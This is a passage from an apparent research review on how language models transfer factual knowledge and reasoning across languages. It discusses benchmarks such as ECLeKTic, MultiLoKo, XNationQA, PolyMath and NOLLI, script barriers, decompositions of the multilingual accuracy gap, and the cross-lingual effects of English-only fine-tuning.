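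The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. Its transfer score takes the questions a model answers correctly in the original language and gives the share it also answers correctly in the others. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0% and GPT-4o 67.0%. The open models, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters, scored between 17% and 40%. Larger Qwen2.5 models knew more facts, but their transfer scores rose with size only up to about 14 billion parameters and changed little above that.

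Transfer varied greatly between pairs of languages. All the facts Gemini had learned in German transferred to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of those it had learned in Portuguese transferred to Japanese. Facts transferred well between languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is not related to the European ones. Direction also mattered. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from articles in other languages transferred to Hindi 59.6% of the time.

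The test assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's text. This will be false for some facts, and if a model saw such a fact in both languages during training, the test will overstate how well the model transfers knowledge between them.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) focuses more on what local people care about. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions about Wikipedia pages popular in that language, after reviewers had removed topics of worldwide interest. Translators then put the 30 non-English sets of questions into English, and the English set into the other 30 languages. Researchers can then test whether a model answers a question about Sweden better in Swedish or in English.

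For most languages, models scored higher on questions about local topics when asked in the local language than in English. On average, the gap was 6.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. These leads are more impressive than they look, because models are generally better at English. Hindi was an exception, as models answered questions about Hindi topics better in English even though they scored reasonably well in Hindi.

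Of the questions that a leading model answered correctly in Swedish, English or both, it answered fewer than half correctly in both. Part of this discrepancy may be due to the marking, which accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one. Even so, a model with similar average scores in the two languages evidently knows partly different things in each.

### The script barrier

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, used both tests to find out what makes recall fail. They ran five reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two versions of Qwen3, and fitted a regression to the answers. A regression estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a correct answer when the other factors stay the same. Theirs included:

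- which model was answering
- which language the fact came from, since some sets of questions are harder than others
- how well the model reads the language of the question, measured by a comprehension test that supplies the passage
- whether the language of the question and that of the fact were the same, belonged to the same family, or used the same script

Reading ability mattered a great deal. After accounting for it, a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Sharing a language or language family had no statistically significant additional effect once the regression included script. If this is right, a model that reads Indonesian well enough can recall a German fact about as well in Indonesian as in German, but it fails more often in Korean.

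This goes against the simplest form of the view, in which every language has its own store of facts. But for many languages, the data cannot separate the effect of script from that of language. No other language in ECLeKTic uses the scripts of Korean, Hebrew or Hindi, so only a question in Korean shares a script with a Korean fact. For someone asking about Korea, a script barrier therefore has the same effect as a language barrier. The finding that language adds nothing beyond script depends heavily on languages written in the Latin alphabet.

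Translation may also inflate the estimate. A little-known Korean name can have several English spellings, and if the translator picks an unusual one, the question becomes harder for reasons unrelated to how the model stores facts. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the regression and turn to experiments that it affects less.

Their first experiment tested whether names are the obstacle. The models almost always wrote their traces in English, whatever the language of the question, so the researchers wrote the opening words of the trace and included the key name in its original script. For an English question about a Korean singer, the opening would include the singer's name in Korean letters. As a control, they used the same opening without the name.

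On ECLeKTic, the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points across three models when the question and the fact were in different scripts, and by 0.5 points otherwise. We would expect a larger gain across scripts if the models had a problem with names, but that problem accounts for only part of the barrier. The name reduced the difference between same-script and different-script questions from 6.6 points to 4.1 for the larger Qwen3 model, but by only about one point for the other two models.

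The second experiment tried to teach the models to deal with unfamiliar spellings themselves. Bandarkar and colleagues generated traces in which the model reasons about what the original form of a name might be, then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on 599 of them and the smaller Qwen3 model on 387. They paid little attention to whether the answers in the traces were right, because they were teaching a habit. Both models improved slightly, with Qwen3 rising from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic and from 15.1% to 16.3% on questions in non-Latin scripts.

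### Facts that a model has but does not find

Neither experiment gave the models the answers. If a model had never learned when the Korean singer was born, her name in Korean letters should not have helped it produce the year. So the models probably had some of the missing facts stored but did not retrieve them from the English spelling. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude from the fine-tuning that models sometimes have the knowledge but fail to access it while reasoning.

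The experiments support this conclusion but don't show how common such cases are. A gain of 0.8 points on ECLeKTic is fewer than 40 of 4,608 answers, and some of those gains could come from understanding the question better. For example, if two singers' names look alike in English, the Korean spelling shows which singer the question is about. A model that confused the two in English would have given the wrong birthday even if it could recall the right one.

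Stronger support comes from hints that Goldman and colleagues gave to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without a hint, it answered 34.5% of the questions correctly in both the original language and the language of the test. Telling it that it could use knowledge from other languages raised this only to 35.3%, while naming the language the fact came from raised it to 41.4%. The name of a language contains no fact about the person or place, but it can improve a guess, for example by suggesting that the answer is a German name. The title of the original Wikipedia article raised the score further, to 47.4%, but a title can give the answer away, as in the Brad Pitt example, where it is the actor's name.

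When the researchers supplied the relevant text in its original language, the score rose to 94.3%. The model could read a passage in German and answer a Korean question about it. The first view predicts this result, which indicates that most of the difficulty is in recall.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, confirmed this with newer models and facts that the models could not have learned in training. They gave each model two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. Only the non-English article contained the answer. Five of the eight models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well when questioned in either language. The other three, open models with 8 billion parameters, were between 12 and 18 percentage points less accurate when the question was in English than when it was in the language of the article with the answer. Small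 models can therefore still have trouble using a fact across languages even when they are given the fact.

Stronger models are also somewhat sensitive to language. When Ki and colleagues altered the English article so that it contradicted the other one, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. The same question may therefore get different answers in Korean and English, even when the model is given the same documents.

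### When English does better than the local language

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) challenges the view most directly. It introduced XNationQA, a test of 49,280 multiple-choice questions about nine countries, in seven languages. The questions cover when wars began, when national leaders were born, and where national parks and UNESCO World Heritage Sites are. If local knowledge stayed with the local language, models should answer questions about Japan best in Japanese and questions about India best in Hindi.

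Tanwar and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found that they often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in the country's own language. GPT-4 correctly located 97% of the national parks across all nine countries when asked in English, but 60% when asked in Chinese. Skill in a language also did not go with knowledge of its country. Several models did better on questions about China, India and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese.

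Facts were also unevenly available across languages, as the recall claim predicts. Of the heritage sites that GPT-4 could locate in at least one language, it could locate 63% in all seven. For Mixtral, a smaller open model, the figure was 2% across all seven languages but 72% across English, German, Spanish and Russian. Russian uses a different alphabet from the other three, so a change of script does not always block recall. But Mixtral's training data may also have covered these sites in Russian, since people write about heritage sites in every major language.

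That also explains much of why the results from XNationQA and MultiLoKo suggest opposite conclusions. XNationQA took its wars, leaders, parks and monuments from lists in the English Wikipedia, so every subject had some coverage in English. MultiLoKo started from pages that were popular in each language and removed topics known worldwide. A model can learn where the Taj Mahal is from plenty of English text, but there is much less English text about a local Bengali radio station.

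Translation also contributes to the difference between the two tests' results. XNationQA's questions were written in English and machine-translated into the other six languages. Language experts rated a sample of the translations highly for grammar, fluency and coherence, but a fluent translation can still get a park's name wrong. MultiLoKo's local questions were written in the local language and then translated into English. Each test therefore gives some advantage to the language its questions were written in, which is also the language that scored higher.

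The choice of model also matters. On MultiLoKo, a larger version of Mixtral was also better in English than in the local languages, by 2.2 points before fine-tuning and 5.4 after it. If a model is weak enough in a language, it loses any advantage from having learned the facts in that language. The XNationQA results show that a country's own language is not always the best one for asking about it. They do not refute the claim about learning, because the facts were already available in English.

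### The best language varies with the question

If neither English nor the local language is always best, a model might do better with a different language for each topic. Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür explored this idea in *Language Specific Knowledge* (2025). In one small trial, they asked Llama 3.1 8B in several languages which sport American women watch most. The model gave the intended answer, tennis, only in Hindi and Japanese.

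They translated three sets of English questions into 15 other languages and had nine small and medium-sized models answer them, reasoning in the language of the question. They grouped similar questions and recorded which language worked best for each group. For a new question, they found the closest group and used its best language. On CultureAtlas, which contains statements about the customs of different countries, this method was 10.4% more accurate in relative terms than the best alternative. On the other two sets, which covered everyday life in different countries and social common sense, the chosen language was usually English.

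The best language often had no obvious link with the culture. For a group of CultureAtlas questions entirely about China, the best language was Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Chinese, depending on the model. If local knowledge were simply tied to text in the local language, Chinese should have been best more consistently.

Some of this variation is probably noise. With 16 languages, one will come first in any group of questions even if several are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues report frequent ties. A language could also come first because GPT-4o-mini, which translated the questions, happened to translate that group into it well. Some questions are also vague. One question is what is true about Samoa, and the correct choice is that Samoan culture has several kinds of group structure.

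The method also improved accuracy on questions that were not used to choose the languages, so chance cannot explain all of the results. The language of a question affects what a model can recall, but knowing which country the question is about is not enough to predict which language will work best.

### The version that survives

Capable models can recall many facts outside the language they learned them in, so the strict view that a fact stays locked in that language is wrong for them. Gemini 2.0 Pro could recall about two-thirds of its ECLeKTic facts in other languages, although the test targets facts with little coverage outside one language. Evidence from XNationQA and research on language-specific knowledge also contradicts the idea that people should always ask about a place in its own language.

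A more modest version of this view fits the evidence better. A model can learn a fact only from text that contains it, and for obscure local facts most of that text is in the local language. The model recalls the fact most easily when the question resembles that text, particularly in how it spells the important names. Both effects are weaker for famous facts, which appear in many languages and so give the model several chances to learn them and several ways to recall them. If nobody discusses a Korean radio presenter in English, the model may reliably recall facts about her only when the question spells her name in Korean.

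The claim about learning is better supported. Saito and colleagues' correlations, the Persian experiment and the results on invented facts all show that text in another language is a poor substitute when it rarely mentions the subject or shares few tokens with the question. The claim about recall also has good support, but its cause is less certain. Script is the best candidate so far, but using the original spelling of a name removed only part of the barrier.

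## How large the gap is, and whether models fail at reading or at reasoning

Missing local knowledge cannot explain why a model scores lower in Swahili than in English on a translated mathematics test. This gap is now small for the strongest models, but it is still large for many smaller ones. Experiments on those smaller models can show whether the model misread the question or reasoned badly about it.

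### The gap in current models

Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives results for four Claude models on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU knowledge test in 42 languages. Each result is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the strongest of the four models, and Haiku 5.5 is the weakest.

| Model | Spanish | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
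| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.0% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Expressing a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score makes the gap look smaller than it may feel to a user. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% of questions right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, a West African language, and make more than twice as many mistakes. If Fable 5.2 scored 95% in English, it would score 93.6% in Yoruba and make about a quarter more mistakes.

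Even so, the improvement has been large. In an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic listed five older models whose Swahili scores were 78.3% to 91.1% of their English scores, and whose Yoruba scores were 52.7% to 80.3%. The two versions use different translations of MMLU, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a better translation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

The remaining differences for Fable 5.2 are too small to interpret. The gap in Yoruba is 1.5%, and each score leaves out up to 1.7% of the questions because Anthropic's safety filters blocked them or the model did not answer. A few mistranslated questions could also produce a gap of that size, even in a model that reads Yoruba perfectly.

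Averages over many languages are less informative about low-resource ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version, reports an average of 94.0% over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, which include Igbo and Chichewa. A model could reach that average by scoring 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other. The same document reports 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

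The gap is much wider in small open models. Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on the PolyMath problems. At the easiest level, it scored 95.2% in English, 89.3% in Korean, 82.1% in Telugu and 73.3% in Swahili. Two difficulty levels higher, it scored 60.3% in English and 45.1% in Swahili.

### Dividing the gap into stages

Kang and colleagues investigated where such gaps come from, looking most closely at Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They tested the models in ten languages, of which only Swahili and Telugu were low-resource, using three of PolyMath's four levels and 257 science and technology questions from MMLU-ProX. Each model attempted every question three times.

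These models write their traces mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. A model therefore has to translate a Swahili question into English before working on it, and Kang and colleagues count a failure to do so as a failure of understanding. Their first intervention removes this step by starting the trace with "I understand the question as", followed by the benchmark's English version, and letting the model continue. The Swahili question stays above the trace. Their second intervention takes the answer from the trace instead of the final response, to exclude errors made in writing that response.

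The added words give no advantage by themselves. When the question was already in English, the opening merely repeated it, and accuracy at the easiest level of PolyMath went from 96.5% to 95.2%. In Swahili the effect was enormous:

- With no intervention, Qwen3-4B scored 29.3%.
- With the answer taken from the trace, it scored 31.7%.
- With the English translation, it scored 88.0%.
- With both, it scored 90.1%.

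English was the model's best language at this level, so the gap for Swahili is 96.5 − 29.3, or 67.2 points. Dividing this gap between the stages takes care because the two interventions can affect each other. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, taking the Swahili answers from the trace gained only 1.1 points without a translation, because few traces had a correct answer that the model could then get wrong in its final response. With the translation, the same step gained 11.8 points. Neither figure is obviously the right measure of how much writing contributes to the gap.

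Kang and colleagues average the two, following the Shapley decomposition, a method for sharing out a joint effect so that the order of the interventions makes no difference. Call the four accuracies *base*, *extraction*, *translation* and *both*. Then:

understanding = ½ × [(translation − base) + (both − extraction)]

writing = ½ × [(extraction − base) + (both − translation)]

reasoning = gap − understanding − writing

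A negative result for understanding or writing counts as zero. For Swahili, understanding comes to ½ × (58.7 + 58.4), or about 58.6 points, and writing to ½ × (2.4 + 2.1), or about 2.3. That leaves 6.4 points for reasoning, less than a tenth of the gap.

The table applies the same formulas to the accuracies that Kang and colleagues publish for Qwen3-4B in six of the languages. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

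| Language | Gap | Understanding | Writing | Left for "reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 11.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | 11.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 5.1 |
| German | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Korean | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 3.0 |

Misreading is the main cause of the gap in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, but not in German or Korean. German scored 88.0% with no intervention, 87.5% with extraction, and 89.6% with the translation, whether or not extraction was added, so the translation closed less than a quarter of the German gap.

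Kang and colleagues conclude that understanding is the main cause of the gap in most cases, but this depends partly on how they combine languages. They weight each language by the size of its gap, so Swahili counts about eight times as much as German. They also include only languages that score significantly below the best one, because with only 125 problems at each level, a small gap can arise by chance. Without that filter, Swahili and Telugu make up 61% of the total gap for Qwen3-4B at this level. Across the other seven languages, by the same calculation, understanding accounts for 55% of the gap and reasoning for 44%. The conclusion is therefore strong for low-resource languages and much weaker for high-resource ones, as Kang and colleagues observe.

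### Is the rest really reasoning?

Kang and colleagues never intervene on reasoning, because they consider it difficult to control directly. The share of the gap they attribute to reasoning therefore also includes recall failures, faulty questions and chance.

The German results are a good reason to doubt the label. With the English translation in the trace, all five models with full published results scored lower on the German problems than on the Bengali ones. For example, gpt-oss-20b scored 84.5% on German and 92.3% on Bengali. In both cases the model had the same English text and reasoned in English, so it is hard to see why German should have damaged its reasoning more than Bengali. Faults in some of the German problems would explain the pattern better. If a German version gives a wrong number, for instance, a correct English version in the trace contradicts it, and the model may follow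 either one. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but Qwen3-4B has no general weakness in German, which was its best language on the science questions, at 77.8% against 77.0% for English. The leftover at the easiest level also amounts to only about eight problems in 125.

When Qwen3-4B was given translations of Swahili questions, its scores did not fall further behind English as the problems demanded more reasoning. It was 8.5 points behind its English score at the easiest level and 3.5 points behind at the hardest level tested (50.4% against 53.9%). If the model reasoned worse about Swahili questions even after understanding them, the gap should have grown. On average, languages scored 95% as high as the best language at both levels with translations, compared with 82% and 85% without them.

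This is good evidence that the model can use its English reasoning on questions asked in Swahili, as long as it understands them. It does not show whether the model could reason in Swahili, because the model hardly ever did. Kang and colleagues note that a model reasoning directly in the question's language may have no separate understanding stage to measure.

The science questions raise a different problem, because many of them require recall as well as calculation. A model recalls facts more easily when the question uses the words in which it learned them. Translating an Arabic physics question into English makes it clearer, but also supplies the English technical terms. Qwen3-4B improved from 73.3% to 78.0% on the Arabic science questions when it had the translation. The method attributes all of that improvement to better understanding, but some of it may come from better recall. The school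 mathematics problems are less open to this objection, so the Swahili result at the easiest level is the most reliable of the set.

### Reading improves with size

The models in this experiment are small, and the stage that fails may depend on size. Kang and colleagues' scores for the easiest level of PolyMath allow a comparison:

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
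| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 7.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 61.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2% | 73.3% | 92.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 78.7% | 88.8% |

From the 4-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one, the English score hardly changed, while the Swahili score rose by 44 points. With the translation, the Swahili score rose by only 4 points, so the larger models' gains in Swahili came mostly from reading it better. A model that reads Swahili about as well as English should therefore have little gap left. The results for Claude Fable 5.2 fit this, although Global-MMLU is a different kind of test and nobody has published how the gap divides between reading and reasoning for a model of that size.

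The larger models' advantage could also come from better training data, and gpt-oss-20b does not fit the trend neatly. It had the highest unaided Swahili score, but the translation helped it less, and neither understanding nor writing explained about 7 points of its 17-point gap. So a stronger model can have a smaller gap, with a smaller share of it due to misreading.

### Translation skill and detecting a misreading

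If misreading causes the gap, models should reason best in the languages they translate best. Kang and colleagues had five models translate general text into English and used GPT-4.1 to grade the translations from 0 to 100. They compared these grades with each model's accuracy in each language at the easiest level of PolyMath, expressed as a share of its accuracy in its best language. The correlation across models and languages was 0.951.

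Correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, however, because a model that has seen plenty of text in a language will tend to be better at everything in it. Comprehensive benchmarks that do not rely on machine translation exist for fewer than 30 languages, so *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) tested whether translation quality could stand in for them. Across nine benchmarks and 14 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, translation quality was a good indicator of success on other tasks in general. A high correlation would therefore be likely even if translation were not a separate step in solving the problem.

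Trying to detect and repair misreadings is a more useful test. Kang and colleagues labelled a problem as misunderstood if the model got it wrong unaided but right when given the correct translation. They trained a small classifier to predict these labels from the model's hidden state at the end of its reasoning trace, using school mathematics problems that were not in the test. On PolyMath problems, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the misunderstood problems and the rest, was 85.5% for Qwen3-4B. Guessing from how often the model misunderstood each language gave 66.2%, and asking GPT-4.1-mini to judge the traces gave 71.7%.

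When the classifier detected a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translated the question into English and the model tried again with the translation in its trace. Average accuracy across the ten languages rose from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% from translating every question. The method translated 19.3% of the questions overall, but 86.4% of the Swahili ones and only 3.7% of the German ones.

The Swahili score rose from 29.3% to 81.3%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain. The method was less successful on the science questions, where it raised the average from 72.7% to 74.3%, while translating everything raised it to 76.5%. The detection is also less precise than the label suggests, because these models give varying answers to the same question. A model that fails once and succeeds on a second attempt may have been luckier without understanding the question any better.

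The experiment also tested translations into Spanish, Arabic, Thai and Telugu. English worked best overall, and results were worse for languages with less text. The second of the three main views predicts this, since a model that reasons in English would have to interpret the text again after it was translated into Telugu.

### Matched puzzles in English and Korean

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend beyond mathematics and science. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including much larger ones, on logic puzzles. The benchmark has 7,500 puzzles in English and Korean. A program generates each puzzle and verifies that it has exactly one solution. The researchers adjusted the program until Gemini 3 Flash, their reference model, solved roughly 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. Most models therefore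 have plenty of room to improve, which is no longer true of MMLU.

The puzzles come in three families:

- **Matched puzzles** exist in both languages and have the same structure in each. There are eight types, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and working out which suspects are guilty from a list of statements.
- **Script puzzles** also exist in both languages but use the letters of each. One type is a cipher, and the other is an addition in which letters stand for digits.
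- **Korean-only puzzles** have no English counterpart and include calendar calculations, kinship terms and exercises with Korean letters.

For the matched puzzles, the program used the same settings in English and Korean. Most of the puzzles differ between the two languages, but they come from the same distribution, so neither set should be harder. The researchers wrote the wording of each version themselves, which avoids the errors that machine translation can introduce.

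Three of the 15 models solved less than 3% of the benchmark, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. On the matched puzzles, the other 12 ranged from scoring 2.7 points higher in Korean to 5.0 points higher in English. The table shows six of these models, with the English score first.

| Model | Matched puzzles | Ciphers | Letter sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 / 82.3 | 95.3 / 93.7 | 96.0 / 97.3 |
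| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.6 / 77.4 | 93.0 / 69.3 | 89.7 / 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 75.8 / 73.7 | 84.7 / 63.0 | 82.0 / 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.3 / 69.5 | 65.0 / 26.7 | 59.7 / 65.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.6 / 55.1 | 55.7 / 0.7 | 48.3 / 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.5 / 44.5 | 74.3 / 5.7 | 52.7 / 56.0 |

Choi and colleagues checked statistically that each model's scores in the two languages were within 10 points of each other, which they count as equivalent. That margin is generous, and they note that equivalence in this sense doesn't imply equal accuracy. Ten of the 12 models scored slightly higher in English, and the average lead across all 12 was 1.4 points, so a small disadvantage for Korean may well be real.

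These results extend Hu and colleagues' work on knowledge-free questions, in which models had to choose an answer without writing out any steps. Sudoku and Minesweeper puzzles also supply every fact needed, but they take many steps to solve, and most models could write out their reasoning. The models' ability to solve them carried over to Korean almost completely. However, a model that reads the Korean puzzle and then reasons in English would get the same result as one that reasons in Korean, so we can't use the scores to decide between the first two views.

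The puzzles are also easy to read, because their wording follows fixed templates and much of a Sudoku problem is a grid of numbers. Korean is a high-resource language, too. The small gap is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that models reason well across languages once they understand the question, but the same puzzles in Swahili or Yoruba would be a stronger test of that finding.

### Ciphers and Korean letters

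On the ciphers, however, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.7 points lower in Korean than in English, and gpt-oss-120b went from solving more than half to almost none. Of the three strongest models, only GPT-5.5 did nearly as well in Korean as in English.

The reason has to do with Hangul, the Korean alphabet, which groups its letters into syllable blocks, each with an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. The word 달 (*dal*, "moon") is one block made of the letters ㄷ, ㅏ and ㄹ. A model decodes an English cipher by shifting each letter along the alphabet by an amount that depends on a keyword. With a Korean cipher, it has to split every block into its letters, change the letters, and put the blocks back together.

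Choi and colleagues isolated these steps using 150 of their Korean-only exercises. A typical exercise is to move the initial consonant of each block one place along a list of 19 consonants. Applied to 달, this turns ㄷ into ㄸ and gives 딸 (*ttal*, "daughter"). The researchers presented the exercises in four ways and averaged the accuracy of the 12 models:

| What the model has to do | Average accuracy |
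|---|---|
| Shift letters that are already separate | 97.9% |
| Split the blocks, then shift | 26.7% |
| Shift, then rebuild the blocks | 28.2% |
| Split, shift and rebuild | 21.9% |

Shifting letters was easy for every model, including those that could not solve any Korean ciphers. Adding either of the other two steps, splitting blocks or rebuilding them, lowered the accuracy of all 12 models. A model's score on the ciphers also correlated with its ability to split and rebuild blocks, but not significantly with its ability to shift letters. So the models could follow the method but had trouble converting between a syllable and its spelling.

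Tokenization is an obvious possible cause, since a model that receives 달 as a single token does not receive its three letters separately. The letter sums complicate this explanation because six of the 12 models did better on them in Korean than in English, even though they use the same Korean letters. Choi and colleagues suggest that a model can treat the letters in a sum as arbitrary symbols, but their published example asks for the value of a whole word, which seems to require some splitting. A sum may be more forgiving because the addition will probably not work out if the model misspells a syllable, while an error in a cipher is harder to detect. The researchers leave the underlying cause open, and they did not run a matching test of spelling in English.

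The size of the cipher gap also depends on the reference model. The English and Korean ciphers are not translations of each other, and Choi and colleagues tuned each set separately until the two were about equally hard for Gemini 3 Flash. A drop of 68.7 points therefore means that, relative to their performance on the English ciphers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much worse than Gemini 3 Flash on the Korean ones. When they retuned the ciphers using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reference, they found Korean settings at which it also solved about three-quarters, a half and a quarter of the puzzles.

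The Korean ciphers test knowledge of Korean as well as reasoning, so they are a weaker counterexample to shared reasoning than they first appear. Models do far worse on them than on the English ciphers, even though they read Korean well enough to solve Sudoku in it and the question states the rule. But they also have to know which letters make up each Korean syllable, which English training cannot teach them. When the researchers gave the models separated letters and asked for separated letters back, the difficulty almost disappeared. Similarly, a question about Hangeul Day becomes simple arithmetic once it includes the date.

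## Whether training in one language improves reasoning in others

To test whether training in one language improves reasoning in others, researchers train a model in one language and measure how its scores in the others change. Similar scores in Korean and English wouldn't be enough to show that training in one improved the other. If reasoning is one skill shared by all languages, training in one should raise scores in the others. It usually does, but it can also damage abilities in languages missing from the training examples.

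### A thousand examples and eight hundred thousand

The s1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 English examples. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged about 81% on MGSM across eleven languages, compared with 70.9% for the original Qwen2.5 model. French rose from 67.6% to 85.2% and Swahili from 40.4% to 55.6%. The original model also improved without this training, to 74.1%, when the prompt included eight worked examples in the language of the question.

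The same comparison included R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model of the same family and size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 English and Chinese samples. It scored 83.6% in English but only 22.4% in both Swahili and Telugu. The original Qwen2.5 model scored 40.4% in Swahili and 50.8% in Telugu.

The paper proposes catastrophic forgetting as the cause. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store the model's knowledge of Swahili. If every example is in English or Chinese, nothing in the training corrects changes that make the model's Swahili worse, and these changes can add up over hundreds of thousands of examples. The s1 models trained on only 1,000 examples, five times each, so their Swahili had much less opportunity to degrade.

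The comparison can't prove this, because the two sets of examples differed in more than size and there is no score for DeepSeek's model before its training. Results from *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allow a before-and-after comparison. Yang and colleagues tested OpenThinker2-7B, which other developers made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning examples. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its English score was 86.0%, up from 74.8% for the original model. Its Swahili score was 12.6%, down from 18.0%, and its Telugu score was 8.4%, down from 26.6%. However, the models were told to respond in the language of the question, so OpenThinker2 may have lost the ability to write solutions in Telugu but not the ability to understand Telugu problems.

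### An index that can mislead

To compare gains across languages, Yang and colleagues use the Multilingual Transferability Index, which divides one relative gain by another:

relative gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before

index = relative gain in a new language / relative gain in the training language

With several training languages, the formula uses their average gain, and with several benchmarks, the index is the average over them. An index of 1 means the model improved by the same proportion in the new language as in the training language.

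The index can be high even when the model does poorly in the second language and the gap between the languages grows. Suppose training in English raises a model's English score from 50% to 60% and its Swahili score from 5% to 7%. The relative gains are 20% and 40%, so the index is 2. But the model still fails 93% of the Swahili problems, and Swahili is now 53 points behind English instead of 45.

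Very low starting scores make relative gains almost meaningless. After reinforcement learning on English problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Tibetan problems rose from 0.8% to 15.0%, a relative gain of 1,775%. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use the index only to supplement accuracy, and their main experiment is easier to judge from the accuracies.

### Adding a second language

In that experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 English problems raised its average MATH500 score across eleven languages from 50.9% to 54.2%. Adding Russian translations of the same problems brought the average to 57.9%. Swahili and Telugu appeared in neither training set, but the Russian problems raised Swahili from 19.4% to 26.2% and Telugu from 27.4% to 33.8%. Adding six more languages brought the average to 59.5%, while English fell from 79.2% to 76.6%.

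Adding translations also doubles the number of training examples, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal totals:

| Training examples | English only | Several languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 55.8% | 57.9% (with Russian) |
| 3,000 | 57.1% | 58.4% (with Russian and French) |

More English examples therefore account for a little under half of the gain from adding Russian. The mixed sets did better even though they contained fewer distinct problems. Adding Bengali, German or Chinese instead of Russian gave similar gains. Adding a second language also helped when the first wasn't English. Training on Chinese problems alone gave 55.0%, and adding Russian raised this to 58.1%.

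Using the same problems in both languages also helped. Yang and colleagues compared training on Russian translations of the English problems with training on 1,000 different Russian problems, using four benchmarks in eleven languages. The translations gave better results in 28 of the 44 benchmark-language combinations and worse results in eight, with an average advantage of 1.0 point. The advantage was 1.6 points for low-resource languages that were not in the training. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on the same problem in two languages helps the model connect the languages, which is plausible, though a one-point difference is weak support.

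When the researchers stopped telling the models which language to respond in, the model trained only on English scored 57.8% and the one trained on English and Russian scored 58.4%, narrowing the gap from 3.7 points to 0.6. Without the instruction, the English-only model responded in the wrong language 76% of the time, while the other model almost never did. The Russian problems therefore seem to have mostly taught the model to keep its reasoning ability while writing in the user's language, and to have added little to its ability to find the answer when it could use any language.

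### Eleven training languages compared

In the largest study of this kind, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of eleven languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, and another copy on a mixture of all eleven.

The problems came from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles and checks the answers. The researchers used 62 types of task for training, including small Sudokus, mazes and prime factorisation, and kept 30 other types for testing. Each type started at its easiest level, became harder when the model solved more than 70% of its last 32 attempts, and could become easier when the model solved less than 10%. Adjusting the difficulty matters for low-resource languages because a problem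 of the right difficulty in English may be far too hard for the same model in Telugu.

A correct answer earned one point, plus half a point if the response followed the required format and another half point if the model reasoned in a particular language, which was English in all the comparisons below. The table gives the nine models' average improvement, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the types used in training.

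| Trained in | Tested in English | French | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
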